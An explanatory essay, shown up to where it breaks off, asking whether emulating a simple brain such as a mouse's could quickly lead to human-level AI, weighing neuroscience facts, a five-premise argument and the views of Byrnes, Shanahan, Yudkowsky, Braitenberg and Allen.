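# Could understanding a simple brain quickly lead to human-level AI?

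## What the question is, and what one needs to know about brains to follow it

A brain emulation is a computer model, built from a scan of a brain, that reproduces the brain's activity and behaviour. A model can count as an emulation even if nobody understands why it works. Neuroscientists have made first attempts at emulating the brains of a worm, a fish larva and a fruit fly, but Schons judged in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025) that no brain model was yet fully accurate biologically.

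Suppose researchers one day built a working copy of a mouse's brain on a computer. Given a simulated body, it would sniff its way around a simulated cage, learn where the food was and freeze at the sight of a simulated cat. How far would those researchers be from human-level AGI (artificial general intelligence), an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work a person can do? *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) defines the target similarly, as a machine at least as smart as humans in most or all facets of intelligence.

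Researchers who built a working copy of a mouse's brain might be close to human-level AI, since a mouse's brain has the same sorts of parts as a person's. Or they might only have reproduced a mouse's abilities at great expense. Judging between these possibilities requires some facts about brains and a clear distinction between copying something and understanding it.

### Neurons, synapses, cortex and plasticity

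A neuron is a cell that specialises in signalling. It receives signals from other cells along a tree of fine branches. When enough of them arrive close together, it typically fires, meaning it sends a brief electrical pulse down a long fibre towards further cells. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes its signal to the next. At most synapses, the first cell releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which makes the second cell more or less likely to fire. At some, electric current flows directly from one cell to the other.

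Each neuron takes part in many synapses. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) found 54.5 million chemical synapses between 139,255 neurons in the brain of one adult female fruit fly, or roughly 390 per neuron. The annotations that accompany this map list more than 8,400 types of neuron. Brains also contain many cells that are not neurons. In *The Absolute Number of Oligodendrocytes in the Adult Mouse Brain*, Valério-Gomes, Guimarães and colleagues (2018) estimated that oligodendrocytes, which insulate neurons' long fibres, make up about a fifth of all the cells in a mouse's brain.

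The cortex is the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain. It is central to perception, planning and, in humans, language, so most discussions of how mammals think focus on it. It makes up 42% of the mass of a mouse's brain and 82% of a human's, according to *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009). Its share of the brain's neurons is much smaller, about 19% in humans. Most of the rest are in the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement.

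Brains learn through plasticity, which is lasting change in the connections between neurons, called synapses. When a mouse discovers which arm of a maze has the food, some of its synapses grow stronger and others weaker, and over time new ones may form and old ones disappear. The mouse's knowledge of the maze is what it has learned. Its learning algorithm is the rule by which its synapses changed, and the same rule would have worked in a different maze.

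### How many neurons

Researchers can trace and count every neuron in the smallest animals. The soil worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, about a millimetre long, has exactly 302, according to *Factors That Determine Connectivity in the Nervous System of Caenorhabditis elegans*.

Mammals have far too many neurons for that. Researchers usually dissolve the brain into a suspension of loose cell nuclei, stir it until it is uniform, count the nuclei in a few drops under a microscope, and use an antibody to find what fraction came from neurons. Herculano-Houzel reports that such a count gave 86 billion neurons for the human brain. She adds that textbooks had for years given the figure as 100 billion, but none of the senior neuroscientists her laboratory asked could name an original source for it.

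Estimates of the number of neurons in a mouse brain still differ. Schons uses about 70 million. *When larger brains do not have more neurons* (Herculano-Houzel, Messeder and colleagues, 2015) reports an average of 47.5 million in 19 male mice born in the same week, with a range from 38.9 to 63.6 million. Those counts leave out the olfactory bulb, which handles smell and adds fewer than 3 million on average. Valério-Gomes and colleagues found 50.5 million in a different strain, compared with about 70 million in earlier work.

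| Animal | Neurons | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | *Factors That Determine Connectivity in the Nervous System of Caenorhabditis elegans* |
| Fruit fly (adult female) | 139,255 | Dorkenwald and colleagues |
| Mouse | about 50 million in direct counts; 70 million is the common round figure | Herculano-Houzel and colleagues; Valério-Gomes and colleagues |
| Human | about 86 billion | Herculano-Houzel |

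A fly has about 460 times as many neurons as the worm, a mouse has several hundred times as many as the fly, and a human has between 1,200 and 1,800 times as many as the mouse, depending on the estimate for the mouse. The step from mouse to human is the largest of the three whichever mouse estimate is used, both in number of neurons added and as a ratio.

### The wiring and the rules

A connectome is a map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which. White, Southgate and colleagues worked out the worm's connectome from electron microscope pictures of successive thin slices (*The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, 1986). The fly's connectome was made by the same basic procedure, with much more automation. Software aligned the pictures and traced each neuron from slice to slice. People then checked and corrected the tracing, at first in fly laboratories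 and later in dedicated teams at Princeton and Cambridge, with help from volunteers.

A connectome might show that neuron A contacts neuron B at twelve places. Software can sometimes predict from the images which neurotransmitter A releases, which gives a fair guess at whether A excites or inhibits B. But the connectome does not directly show how strongly B responds or how quickly it recovers after firing. Because it comes from a scan of dead tissue, it records the connections at only one moment, so it does not show whether they would have been stronger the next day or what learning algorithm shaped them. All of this depends on the rules by which neurons compute and change, which researchers have to study by other means, mainly by recording neurons in living animals.

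Wiring also varies between individuals. The fly connectome and an earlier, partial map from another fly largely match in their strong connections and in the number of cells of each type. The main neurons of the mushroom body, which flies need to learn about smells, vary much more. Some of that variation could come from what each fly experienced and some from chance in how its brain grew, but two maps are not enough to separate these causes.

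### Scanning, modelling, running

Eth describes emulation as three steps: researchers scan a brain, translate the scan into a model, and run the model on a computer.

In practice the first step involves more than one kind of measurement. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, distinguishes the brain's wiring from its neural activity. Researchers get the wiring from dead tissue cut into ultra-thin sections, but they can only record activity in a living animal, using implanted electrodes or proteins that make active neurons glow under a microscope. It is still unclear how fine a scan has to be. Eth expects that emulating a human brain will require probes small enough to study what happens inside synapses, in living tissue and on a large scale, because much of the brain's information processing happens below the level of the whole cell. If Eth is right, a connectome leaves out a good deal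 that matters.

The second step turns the measurements into equations. Each neuron becomes a formula that calculates its activity from the signals it receives from other neurons. The connectome determines which formulas feed into which. The formulas also contain parameters, which are adjustable numbers such as the strength of a synapse. Modellers tune these until the digital neurons behave like the recorded ones. Schons estimates that even a simple digital neuron has between 100 and 10,000 parameters. He thinks the main obstacle to emulation is the shortage of data for setting them, more than any shortage of computing power.

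To run the model, the computer feeds it an input, such as a simulated taste or a patch of light, calculates how every neuron responds, and passes the results along the connections. It repeats this for each small slice of time. If the model has a virtual body, its output moves the body, and the movement changes what the model senses next. Schons estimates that a mouse brain made of the simplest possible digital neurons would need about 20 GPUs, the chips that most AI runs on, and a human brain about 20,000. More detailed neurons would require more GPUs.

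There is no agreed point at which such a model becomes an emulation. Schons's guide proposes a lower bar, called biologically faithful emulation. It requires a verified wiring diagram of all the neurons, a variety of neural and non-neural cell types, neuron models with several compartments each, connections that grow and wither, interacting chemical systems that modulate whole circuits, timing to the millisecond, and a virtual body. A model could include still more detail, down to the random motion of single molecules. Schons also treats biological accuracy and behavioural accuracy as separate scales, which seems sensible because a model could be right about the cells and still produce an animal that does almost nothing.

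### Copying and understanding

A person can copy a thing perfectly without knowing how it works. The best-known way of making this precise comes from David Marr, a British neuroscientist who studied vision, in his book *Vision* (1982). Marr held that any machine that processes information can be explained at three levels. The first is what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The second is the algorithm, which includes the steps from input to output and the form in which the machine holds the quantities involved. The third is the hardware, the physical parts that carry out the steps.

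Marr illustrated the levels with a cash register. It computes addition, because a customer should owe the sum of the prices, whatever order the goods are rung up in. Its algorithm might be the one children learn at school: add the rightmost digits, carry if necessary, and move one column to the left. Its hardware might be toothed wheels in an old machine and transistors in a new one. The levels are only loosely related. A register that works in binary uses a different algorithm to compute the same sums, and the school algorithm runs equally well on wheels, transistors or paper.

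A technician who has never heard of arithmetic could take a cash register apart, measure every wheel and build a duplicate. Copying the hardware would be enough to make the duplicate give the right totals, but she could not explain what the totals are for, and she would not know how to begin building a machine that multiplies. However, she could open her duplicate, stop it halfway through a sum and tamper with it as she pleased, which would make it much easier to work out the algorithm than it would be from the customer's side of the counter.

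With an emulated mouse brain, neuroscientists would be in roughly the same position as the technician. They would have the hardware level, in digital form, and the behaviour that goes with it. Informed people disagree about whether neuroscientists could then find the algorithms, and about whether a brain has algorithms as tidy as column addition.

### Three kinds of project

"Building a mind with the help of neuroscience" can mean more than one kind of project, and people who discuss AI and brains often switch from one meaning to another.

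Emulation copies a particular brain. Eth has the human case in mind, in which the result resembles the person scanned, but the word also applies to copying the brain of a mouse or a fly. In brain-inspired AI, which Eth calls neuromorphic AGI, researchers study brains, pick out features that seem important, and build a program around them without copying any particular brain. The third kind of project doesn't draw on brains at all. Programmers devise the algorithms themselves, and according to Eth they would need only sufficiently advanced computing hardware and AI research.

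Eth observes that brain-inspired AI requires more conceptual understanding of the brain, while emulation requires more detailed understanding. In Marr's terms, researchers building a brain-inspired program must find at least part of the brain's algorithm and rewrite it for other hardware, whereas those emulating a circuit can in principle reproduce it without knowing what it is for.

Some systems are hard to classify. Eth places a model of a generic human brain, one not copied from any particular person, somewhere between emulation and brain-inspired AI. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are also hard to place because they run on what engineers call neural networks. Schons maintains that these networks have very little in common with brain tissue, and he compares them to aeroplanes, which fly with jet engines and a metal frame rather than feathers and muscle.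 The word "simulation" also needs care, because Schons uses it in two ways. His guide calls language models successful "brain simulation models" because they match outward behaviour without the inner structure, while his essay denies that they are brain simulators because the structure differs.

Someone who thinks a working emulation of a mouse brain would bring human-level AGI close may have either of two routes in mind. In the first, engineers enlarge or improve the emulation itself, which they could do without understanding how the mouse brain works. In the second, scientists use the emulation to learn general principles and write a new, brain-inspired program based on them, which would require that understanding.

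## The case that one small brain would be enough

Some people expect that human-level AI would follow fairly soon once scientists could look for the principles of intelligence in a working emulation of a mouse's brain. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Researchers can copy a small mammal's brain into a running model.
2. Experiments on the model would show how it works.
3. What the experiments show would be a few general principles.
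4. The same principles produce human intelligence.
5. Engineers could apply and enlarge those principles quickly.

The argument starts from a running model because a neuroscientist can record only some of a living mouse's neurons some of the time, and she can't put the same mouse through the same moment twice. With a model, she could rewind, silence one type of cell and run the moment again. Schons considers this the unique advantage of emulations, which combine the manipulability of a computer model with the biological realism of an actual nervous system. The brain should be a mammal's because flies and worms have no cortex, and small because small brains are cheaper to scan.

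The copy might not have to be perfect. In *Singularity Rising*, Miller (2012) notes that human brains keep working after a blow to the head, a parasitic infection or a change of temperature, so they would probably tolerate small copying errors too. A mouse's brain is presumably about as sturdy. But Miller cautions that copying might introduce kinds of changes that brains never needed to evolve protection against.

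Without premise 2, the researchers would have little more than a digital mouse. Schons expects that building brains on computers will lead people to understand neuroscience, and he quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, "What I cannot create, I do not understand." Taken literally, though, Feynman's remark means that we must create something to understand it. Premise 2 needs the reverse, that creating a brain leads to understanding it, and the technician who duplicates a cash register without knowing arithmetic is a counterexample.

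The experiments could also succeed completely without helping anyone build human-level AI. Suppose a mouse's brain used four thousand separate mechanisms, each suited to one job, such as judging the age of a scent mark. Listing them all would let scientists understand the mouse, but it wouldn't tell them how to build anything else. The argument needs premise 3 to rule this out. It needs premise 4 because even if there are only a few principles, they might explain how a mouse finds its way home but not how a person learns algebra.

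The argument includes premise 5 because decades can pass between learning a principle and putting it to use. Physicists worked out in the 1930s how stars release energy by fusing hydrogen, but nobody yet sells electricity from a fusion power station.

The argument needs all five premises to be true. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together only about a 33% chance. Human-level AI could still arrive another way. The writers who come closest to defending the argument each leave out at least one of its steps.

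### What should follow if intelligence is intelligible

*How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010) calls intelligence highly intelligible if a few simple principles, like those of physics, are enough to yield efficient algorithms for it. This is the idea behind premise 3, and the paper examines what it would imply. Intelligence is less intelligible the more those algorithms have to be a collection of separate solutions to special cases. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, was near the highly intelligible end of this scale. He guessed that human-level AI might take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the Manhattan Project coming after the conceptual breakthroughs. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby are among those near the other end, who see the human mind as a Swiss army knife of separate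 adaptations.

The word "efficient" in the definition matters because mathematicians already know of simple algorithms that are about as general as an algorithm can be. One of them fits into 100 lines of Python. Given unlimited computing power and ever more data, it will eventually predict any source of data at least as well as any other computable method. Another finds and runs a nearly optimal procedure for any problem in a given class. Its running time is within a factor of five of the shortest that anyone could prove possible, plus a fixed amount of extra time so large that the algorithm is useless in practice. General intelligence is therefore simple with unlimited computing power. Salamon and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't show whether any algorithm that is both general and simple could run on realistic hardware.

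They also discuss the "No Free Lunch" theorems, which show that a learning algorithm can beat others only if its assumptions suit the world it operates in. If one kind of intelligence is useful for many learning tasks, those tasks must have regularities in common. This seems to modestly support premise 4. Mice and people live in the same physical world, where objects persist and nearby things tend to be related, so a brain that exploits these regularities would be useful to either species. But a mouse's brain also contains assumptions that suit only a mouse's life, and the theorems don't show how much of its ability depends on those assumptions.

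The paper is mainly about what to expect if intelligence is highly intelligible. In that case, human-level AI should come from a conceptual breakthrough rather than from gradually adding hardware or special-case tricks. It should come without much warning, presumably because a theory can be missing one year and complete the next. If the progress comes from neuroscience, researchers can be expected to "see why the brain works" and build brain-inspired AI before anyone can emulate a whole brain.

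If intelligence is very intelligible, it might grow rather suddenly once it passed the human level, because superhuman AIs would be much better than people at designing still better algorithms. But people might also understand powerful designs well enough to show that they are safe. If intelligence is not very intelligible, Salamon and colleagues expect gradual development, black-box methods and systems too complicated to control in advance.

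Their prediction that brain-inspired AI would come first raises a problem for premise 1. If the principles are easy to see, researchers may well find them in recordings from living animals, or in a model of one patch of cortex, long before they can emulate a complete mouse brain. A stronger case for premise 3 therefore makes the emulation less necessary. Emulating a mouse brain would matter most if the principles were simple but so well hidden that researchers could find them only by experimenting on a complete model that they could alter in any way.

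Salamon and colleagues read the evolution of animal intelligence as mildly favourable to the case, but the evidence from human culture and from AI research up to 2010 was mixed. Whole communities became more capable through simple innovations such as the scientific method and market economics, but also through special techniques such as potato farming and plastics. In AI, Bayesian decision networks (a general method for reasoning with probabilities) had contributed to progress, but so had special tricks such as PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages.

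They conclude that theory and evidence "weakly suggest" that methods for designing AI are relatively intelligible, and they call the evidence extremely preliminary. This is fairly weak support for premise 3. The evidence also concerns a slightly different question, because there could be a simple way to build intelligence that brains don't use.

### A simple core inside a complicated brain

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, accepts that brains are complicated but doesn't think it matters much. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he suggests that the brain probably does some useful things in ways that are inscrutable in practice. He thinks engineers can ignore most of them.

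He explains why in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety series just finished*, where he calls understanding the brain well enough to build brain-like AGI a "dramatically easier task" than understanding the brain. He likens it to knowing how to train a ConvNet, a type of neural network that recognises images. A competent programmer can write the training procedure in an afternoon. Training then sets millions of numbers in the network, and the programmer may have no idea what most of them do. The procedure corresponds to the brain's learning algorithm, and the numbers correspond to what the brain has learned. Innate circuits add complexity, but an engineer who wants a program that learns physics doesn't need the ones that make a mouse freeze when it smells a fox.

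Engineers have succeeded before without copying biological detail. A cochlear implant gives many deaf people useful hearing by turning sound into electrical signals for the auditory nerve, without reproducing the workings of the inner ear. But the engineers knew what the ear was for, and nobody has an equally clear description of what a patch of cortex does.

Byrnes develops the claim furthest in his two-part series on "foom" (a very sudden rise to superhuman AI) and "doom". In the first part, *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that there is an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that large language models lack. He thinks developers compensate with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering labour.

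Byrnes's evidence that such a core exists is the human cortex. He thinks it is more or less a single learning algorithm repeated across the whole sheet, a hypothesis that *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* traces back to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle. For readers who reject this, Byrnes has a fallback argument. The design of the whole human brain has to fit into the genome, which is rather small, and little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet with that one design, humans invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which has any obvious connection with life on the African savannah. The fallback is weaker than it looks, because a design that fits in a small genome can still be messy.

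Byrnes acknowledges that little is known about the core itself. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and there are dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do. As a test, he proposes that programmers should be able to turn a correct and complete theory into a simulation that does everything the cortex does, from seeing to running a company. No theory so far has produced more than what he calls unimpressive toy models. The same test would suit premise 2, because an explanation of an emulated mouse cortex should let a programmer write a new program that learns as the mouse does.

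If the core exists and someone finds it, Byrnes expects the rest to go very quickly. He guesses that AI of human level and human speed would run on something like one consumer gaming GPU, and that training it from scratch would need no more. He expects that getting from the new approach's first impressive result to superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. By contrast, he reads *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario about the development of superhuman AI, as requiring millions of person-years for the same step. He also argues that companies would not have to adapt the AI to each new line of work. He points out that the world's eight billion people share basically one brain design, and that a person who wants to do industrial design can just learn how.

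These numbers support premise 5 less than they might seem to. Byrnes's main stated reason for expecting so little research to remain is the simple core, so anyone who doubts the core should also doubt the estimate of 30 person-years. He bases the hardware figure on his opinions about what the brain computes, and he doesn't defend it in the essay.

Byrnes answers the objection that someone would already have found so powerful a method by pointing out that people took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases, and that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, remains unproved despite a million-dollar prize. These examples show that a simple idea can stay hidden for a long time, but not that this is common, and Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare in technologies with extreme profit potential. His forecast for AGI is "probably 5–25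 years", though he admits that nobody really knows. He doesn't see language models as a smooth path to superintelligence, but he estimates that more than 95% of the people who work on AI alignment, safety and governance do. His claim about the cortex could be true even if they are right about language models.

Byrnes's argument starts from the human brain, so it doesn't depend on emulating a mouse and doesn't need premise 4. In *New version of intro to brain-like AGI safety*, he observes that brain-like algorithms can by definition do every intelligent thing that humans can. That is true of algorithms found in a human brain, but an algorithm found in a mouse's brain is guaranteed to do only what mice can do. Concluding that it could do more requires the further assumption that mice and humans share it. Byrnes does believe that a patch of human cortex does much the same calculation as a patch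 of a rat's, but this is an additional hypothesis, and human achievements are not evidence for it.

### What a half-finished emulation would give away

Some people draw a warning from the same premises. Emulation appeals to many who worry about AI, because a faithful copy of a person would presumably have that person's values. But Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, points out that work towards emulation may instead produce AI that mimics only some aspects of how the cortex is organised, and there is no particular reason to expect such a system to share human values.

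This might happen partway through a project to emulate a brain. The project needs models of single neurons, a wiring diagram, rules of plasticity and some account of the chemistry that acts over hours and days. Researchers won't finish these at the same time, because cells near the surface of the brain are easier to record than deep ones, and electrical pulses are easier to measure than changes in gene activity. So for years the project would have good models of some parts and poor models of others. If researchers published an accurate rule for how cortical synapses change with experience, an AI company could try it out in a program right away, even though the rule wouldn't be enough to emulate a whole mouse, let alone a person.

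A shortage of data adds to the problem, because modellers who can't measure a parameter can use machine learning to search for a value that makes the model perform well. This makes the model more capable without necessarily making it more like the brain. A developer who wanted a useful program rather than a faithful copy would do the same.

A cautious project could try to copy the brain without studying it. Scanning and simulating every atom might work in principle, but nobody has a practical way to do it. All proposals for affordable emulation leave out detail, and knowing which details are safe to omit requires some understanding of how the brain works. The project could instead omit plasticity and reproduce only the fast electrical signals. This would avoid revealing the learning algorithm, but the model would form no lasting memories and would probably diverge from the original within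 minutes.

Connectomes look like the least risky product, since they reveal the learning algorithm only indirectly.

Investors are already funding a company that could use such findings. One of the neuroscientists at the start-up Flourish has said that it collects data to discover the brain's core algorithm. Flourish reportedly raised $500 million in a funding round backed by Jeff Bezos (Deutscher, 2026, *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*). The round shows that investors take the idea seriously, but it isn't evidence that the algorithm exists.

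The warning depends on premise 3. If intelligence required thousands of mechanisms that work only in combination, a company that obtained ten of them would gain very little. People who fear partial emulations therefore agree, at least roughly, with the optimists about how brains work, but disagree about whether finding out would be good.

### From mouse to human, and how quickly

Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, is more explicit than Bostrom or Byrnes about starting with a mouse. In *The Technological Singularity* (2015), he describes how researchers might scan a mammal's brain in detail, simulate it, and connect the simulation to a robot or a virtual body. Wyatt (2020), in a review of the book, reports that Shanahan predicts roughly mouse-level AI in the near term, on assumptions he considers fairly conservative, and that engineers could then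 gradually upgrade it towards human level.

"Predicts" may be too strong a word. Penguin Random House describes Shanahan's aim in the book as investigating a range of scenarios, not making predictions. Wyatt himself notes that Shanahan thinks it is a mistake to suggest that human-level AI is just around the corner, and also a mistake to suppose that it will never come. So Shanahan supports the order of events in the argument (mouse first, person later) more than its speed. Engineers could also make his upgrades in two ways. They could enlarge the simulated mouse brain using principles they had learned from it, as premises 2 and 3 require, or they could adjust the simulation's many parameters and keep whatever helped. Shanahan has the second method in mind when he discusses giving a simulated brain the equivalent of caffeine, without the side effects on a body.

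The case for speed rests on some simple arithmetic. With the common round figure for the mouse, the ratio of human to mouse neurons is:

86,000,000,000 ÷ 70,000,000 ≈ 1,200

The step from mouse to human takes slightly more than ten doublings, since ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024. The lower direct counts for the mouse give a ratio of about 1,700, which still takes fewer than eleven. If people and mice share a design, engineers who understood the mouse brain would already have done the difficult thinking. They would mostly need more hardware and a way to train the larger system.

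Getting enough hardware might not take long, because engineers could buy more chips instead of waiting for faster ones. If chips doubled in speed every two years, ten doublings would take about twenty years. The largest AI companies already operate many more than the 20,000 GPUs that Schons estimates for a human brain made of the simplest digital neurons, though more realistic neurons would require more, perhaps far more. If Byrnes is right that one gaming GPU is enough, the cost of hardware hardly matters.

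Training is the larger obstacle. A scan of a mouse brain gives the connections for its 70 million neurons, but not for the other 86 billion or so that a human-sized brain would need. Engineers would have to give the added neurons some initial wiring and let them learn the rest. To do that, they would need the brain's rules for growth and learning, which a snapshot of an adult mouse doesn't directly show. This is perhaps the best reason the argument requires understanding the brain, not just scanning it.

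The learning would also take time. Suppose the enlarged brain needed as much experience as a person gets in 18 years. At biological speed on 20,000 GPUs, a single upbringing would use 360,000 GPU-years. Running it ten times faster would take about 200,000 GPUs and a little under two years, if the work divided neatly among the chips. Engineers would probably have to start again several times, because the first attempts are unlikely to go well. "Quickly" might then mean five or ten years after someone understood the mouse brain. That is fast compared with most technologies, but much slower than the sudden jump Byrnes describes.

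All of this assumes that the number of neurons is a fair measure of the difference between the two species. It also assumes that human neurons are of the same types as a mouse's and follow the same rules, that abilities keep growing as the network does, and that someone can give the larger brain suitable experience, including a body, companions and a language to learn from them.

The assumption of a shared design is the hardest to satisfy, because the parts of the brain don't all scale equally between species. The cortex's share of brain mass is about twice as large in humans as in mice, so engineers who enlarged every part of a mouse's brain by the same factor would end up with far too little cortex. To get human proportions, they would need to know which parts to enlarge, by how much, and how to connect them, which they couldn't learn from a mouse.

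## The case that biological intelligence is not simple enough

People who doubt that a mouse's brain would lead to human-level AI usually say that brains are too complicated, which can mean three things. Some mean that the brain has no small set of principles to find, so they reject premise 3. Others accept that such principles may exist but think nobody could extract them from a working brain, so they reject premise 2. Still others reject premise 4 because they think a mouse's brain would reveal real principles, but not the ones that make people intelligent.

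Critics often conflate these claims, though each needs its own evidence. For example, a long list of specialised circuits would count against premise 3 but not premise 2, because scientists might understand every circuit on the list.

### A box of tools

Cosmides and Tooby compare the mind to a Swiss army knife because they think different problems need different tools. A rule that helps an animal choose food, such as "prefer what is sweet", would not help it choose a mate. They therefore expect natural selection to have produced many separate mechanisms.

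Their best-known evidence is a series of reasoning experiments that Cosmides published in 1989. She showed people four cards and a rule of the form "if P, then Q", and asked which cards they would have to turn over to see whether anything broke the rule. About a quarter chose correctly when the rule described something unfamiliar, compared with about three quarters when it concerned a benefit that people had to earn, such as a food reserved for men with a tattoo. Cosmides concluded that people have an evolved mechanism for catching cheats. But the psychologists Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak had already proposed that people learn general rules about permission from experience, which could also explain why such problems are easier.

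The psychologist Gary Marcus argues in *Kluge* (2008) that evolution made the mind a kluge, an engineer's word for a clumsy solution that works well enough. His main example is memory. A computer stores each item at a known address and can always fetch it from there. People retrieve memories through cues, so they forget things when the right cue is missing, and they confuse where they parked today with where they parked yesterday.

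This example may not count against premise 3. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a simple network of artificial neurons, with a single learning rule, that recalls a whole stored pattern when given part of it. The network also mixes up patterns that are too similar. So human memory may be clumsy because it follows a simple principle, rather than because evolution patched it together from many.

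### Why evolution would build a brain this way

Natural selection can only modify what already exists. Stanford University's *Introduction to Neuroscience* compares this constraint to that of a communications network whose owners keep old cables in service because they can't easily cut off their customers. Animals likewise have to stay alive in every generation, so evolution can't take the brain out of service to redesign it.

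The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, explains how this leads to layers. Evolution has no foresight, so a new feature spreads only if it is useful immediately. If it works only in combination with other features, those must already be common. He imagines an eye that needs five parts, each dependent on a separate gene that 20% of the population carries. The chance of one animal having all five is:

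0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 1 in 3,125

An eye evolves one part at a time, because all its parts would hardly ever appear together for selection to act on. One part spreads through the whole population because it is useful by itself, then another spreads because it improves on the first, and so on. Once many later parts depend on an early one, a mutation that simplified the early part would probably break something else.

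Old parts of the brain also acquire new functions. Brains had areas for sight and hearing long before abstract thought, and this tissue used energy even when inactive. Yudkowsky suspects that some thinking therefore ended up in the sensory areas, even where a human designer would have built a separate system.

He concludes that intelligence is "the complex expression of a complex set of principles". In his view, it comes from many specialised subsystems that depend on each other, much as the organs of a body do. He accuses AI researchers of "physics envy", meaning the hope that one discovery will explain intelligence the way one equation can explain many physical phenomena. He also quotes Cosmides and Tooby, who wrote that evolution has "no privileged tendency" to produce designs that work by simple, general principles.

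Even if evolution has no preference for simple, general designs, it could still produce one when it was useful, and the ability to learn is useful to almost any animal whose surroundings change. Evolution can also duplicate a circuit that works instead of inventing another. And a circuit that looks specialised may do something more general. Yudkowsky's example is an area of cortex that seems devoted to recognising faces, but evidence from brain damage suggested that people also use it to acquire other kinds of very fine visual expertise.

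Yudkowsky's remaining evidence was the history of AI up to 2002, in which researchers had repeatedly promised too much from programs built around a single idea. This evidence is much weaker now, because developers have since achieved a great deal with one idea, training large neural networks, although their success doesn't show that brains work in a similarly uniform way.

Some scientists infer that the brain is complicated because what it produces is complicated. Stephen Smith, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute in Seattle, doubts that a simple, easily understood machine could explain all of human feeling, art and war. But people learn much of what they feel strongly about and fight over. A simple learning algorithm could produce very varied results from varied experience, just as the short rules of chess allow a huge number of different games.

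In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, the psychologist Steven Pinker raises a different doubt with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He compares a person's IQ to a magazine's overall rating of a car. The rating can be meaningful, since cars with better engines may also tend to have better sound systems, but it doesn't explain how engines work. Pinker thinks AI likewise consists of many particular methods, which people wrongly treat as a single quantity called intelligence. Aaronson replies that a nineteenth-century sceptic could have said the same about computers, asking what playing music, keeping a calendar and doing difficult calculations could possibly have in common. Pinker seems right that correlated test scores are poor evidence for a single mechanism, though Aaronson's example shows that a variety of abilities is also poor evidence for many mechanisms.

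### Building downhill, analysing uphill

Even if intelligence has only a few principles, researchers might not be able to find them by examining a brain. Valentino Braitenberg, who analysed small nervous systems and designed artificial ones, proposed a rule of "downhill synthesis and uphill analysis", meaning that it is usually easier to build a circuit that behaves in a certain way than to explain how an existing circuit does so.

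His book *Vehicles* (1984) illustrates the rule with imaginary toy cars. One car has two light sensors at the front and two motors at the back, and each sensor makes the motor on its own side run faster in brighter light. A lamp to the right makes the right-hand motor run faster, so the car turns left, away from the lamp. If the builder crosses the two wires, the car turns towards the lamp and accelerates into it. Either car would be easy to build, but someone who saw only the behaviour might conclude that one car feared lamps and the other hated them, and might waste years looking for a part that produces fear.

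Braitenberg concluded from this that people who analyse a mechanism tend to overestimate how complicated it is. If he was right, some of the brain's apparent complexity may come from the difficulty of analysing it. That should worry critics of premise 3, because the harder the brain is to analyse, the less weight we should give to neuroscientists' impression that it has no simple principles.

He also pointed out that nobody can identify a hidden mechanism from behaviour alone, because many different mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. An emulated mouse brain would remove this obstacle, since researchers could inspect every connection. But they would still have to work out what the connections did, in a system with about 70 million neurons instead of two sensors and two motors.

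In 2000 the roboticist Hans Moravec used Braitenberg's rule to predict which approach would reach human-level AI first. Writing on the website Edge, he said that simulating whole animal nervous systems, complete with hormones and plasticity, might become possible in the coming decades. He thought these simulations would greatly speed up neuroscience but would reach human-level AI later than robots that developers improved by trial and error. Engineers would understand the simulations too poorly to modify their designs, detailed simulation would be expensive, and ethical obstacles would slow the work as it approached human scale.

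He has been right so far that simulated animals would not win. AI companies have made enormous progress without emulating any brain. But this is weak evidence for Braitenberg's rule. Emulation fell behind before researchers had a complete mouse brain to analyse, so we don't know whether they could have understood it.

### The complexity brake

The best-known version of the objection is "The Singularity Isn't Near", which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. It attacked the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected the "singularity", the point at which machines far surpass human intelligence, in about 2045. Kurzweil based his forecast on what he called the Law of Accelerating Returns, the idea that information technology improves exponentially.

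Allen and Greaves answered that such laws "work until they don't", and that faster computers would not be enough in any case because someone would also have to write the software. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes their view that this "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition", which they thought scientists had only begun to develop.

They expected that understanding to come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. The closer neuroscientists look at the brain, the more variation they find, and the more often they have to revise what they thought they knew. *Existential risk from AI* quotes their argument that each further step into a natural system typically requires more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. Breakthroughs come at irregular intervals and don't arrive when predicted. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity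 Isn’t Near* lists examples from the article, including the discovery of long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of synapses, and the discovery that the cortex is organised in columns.

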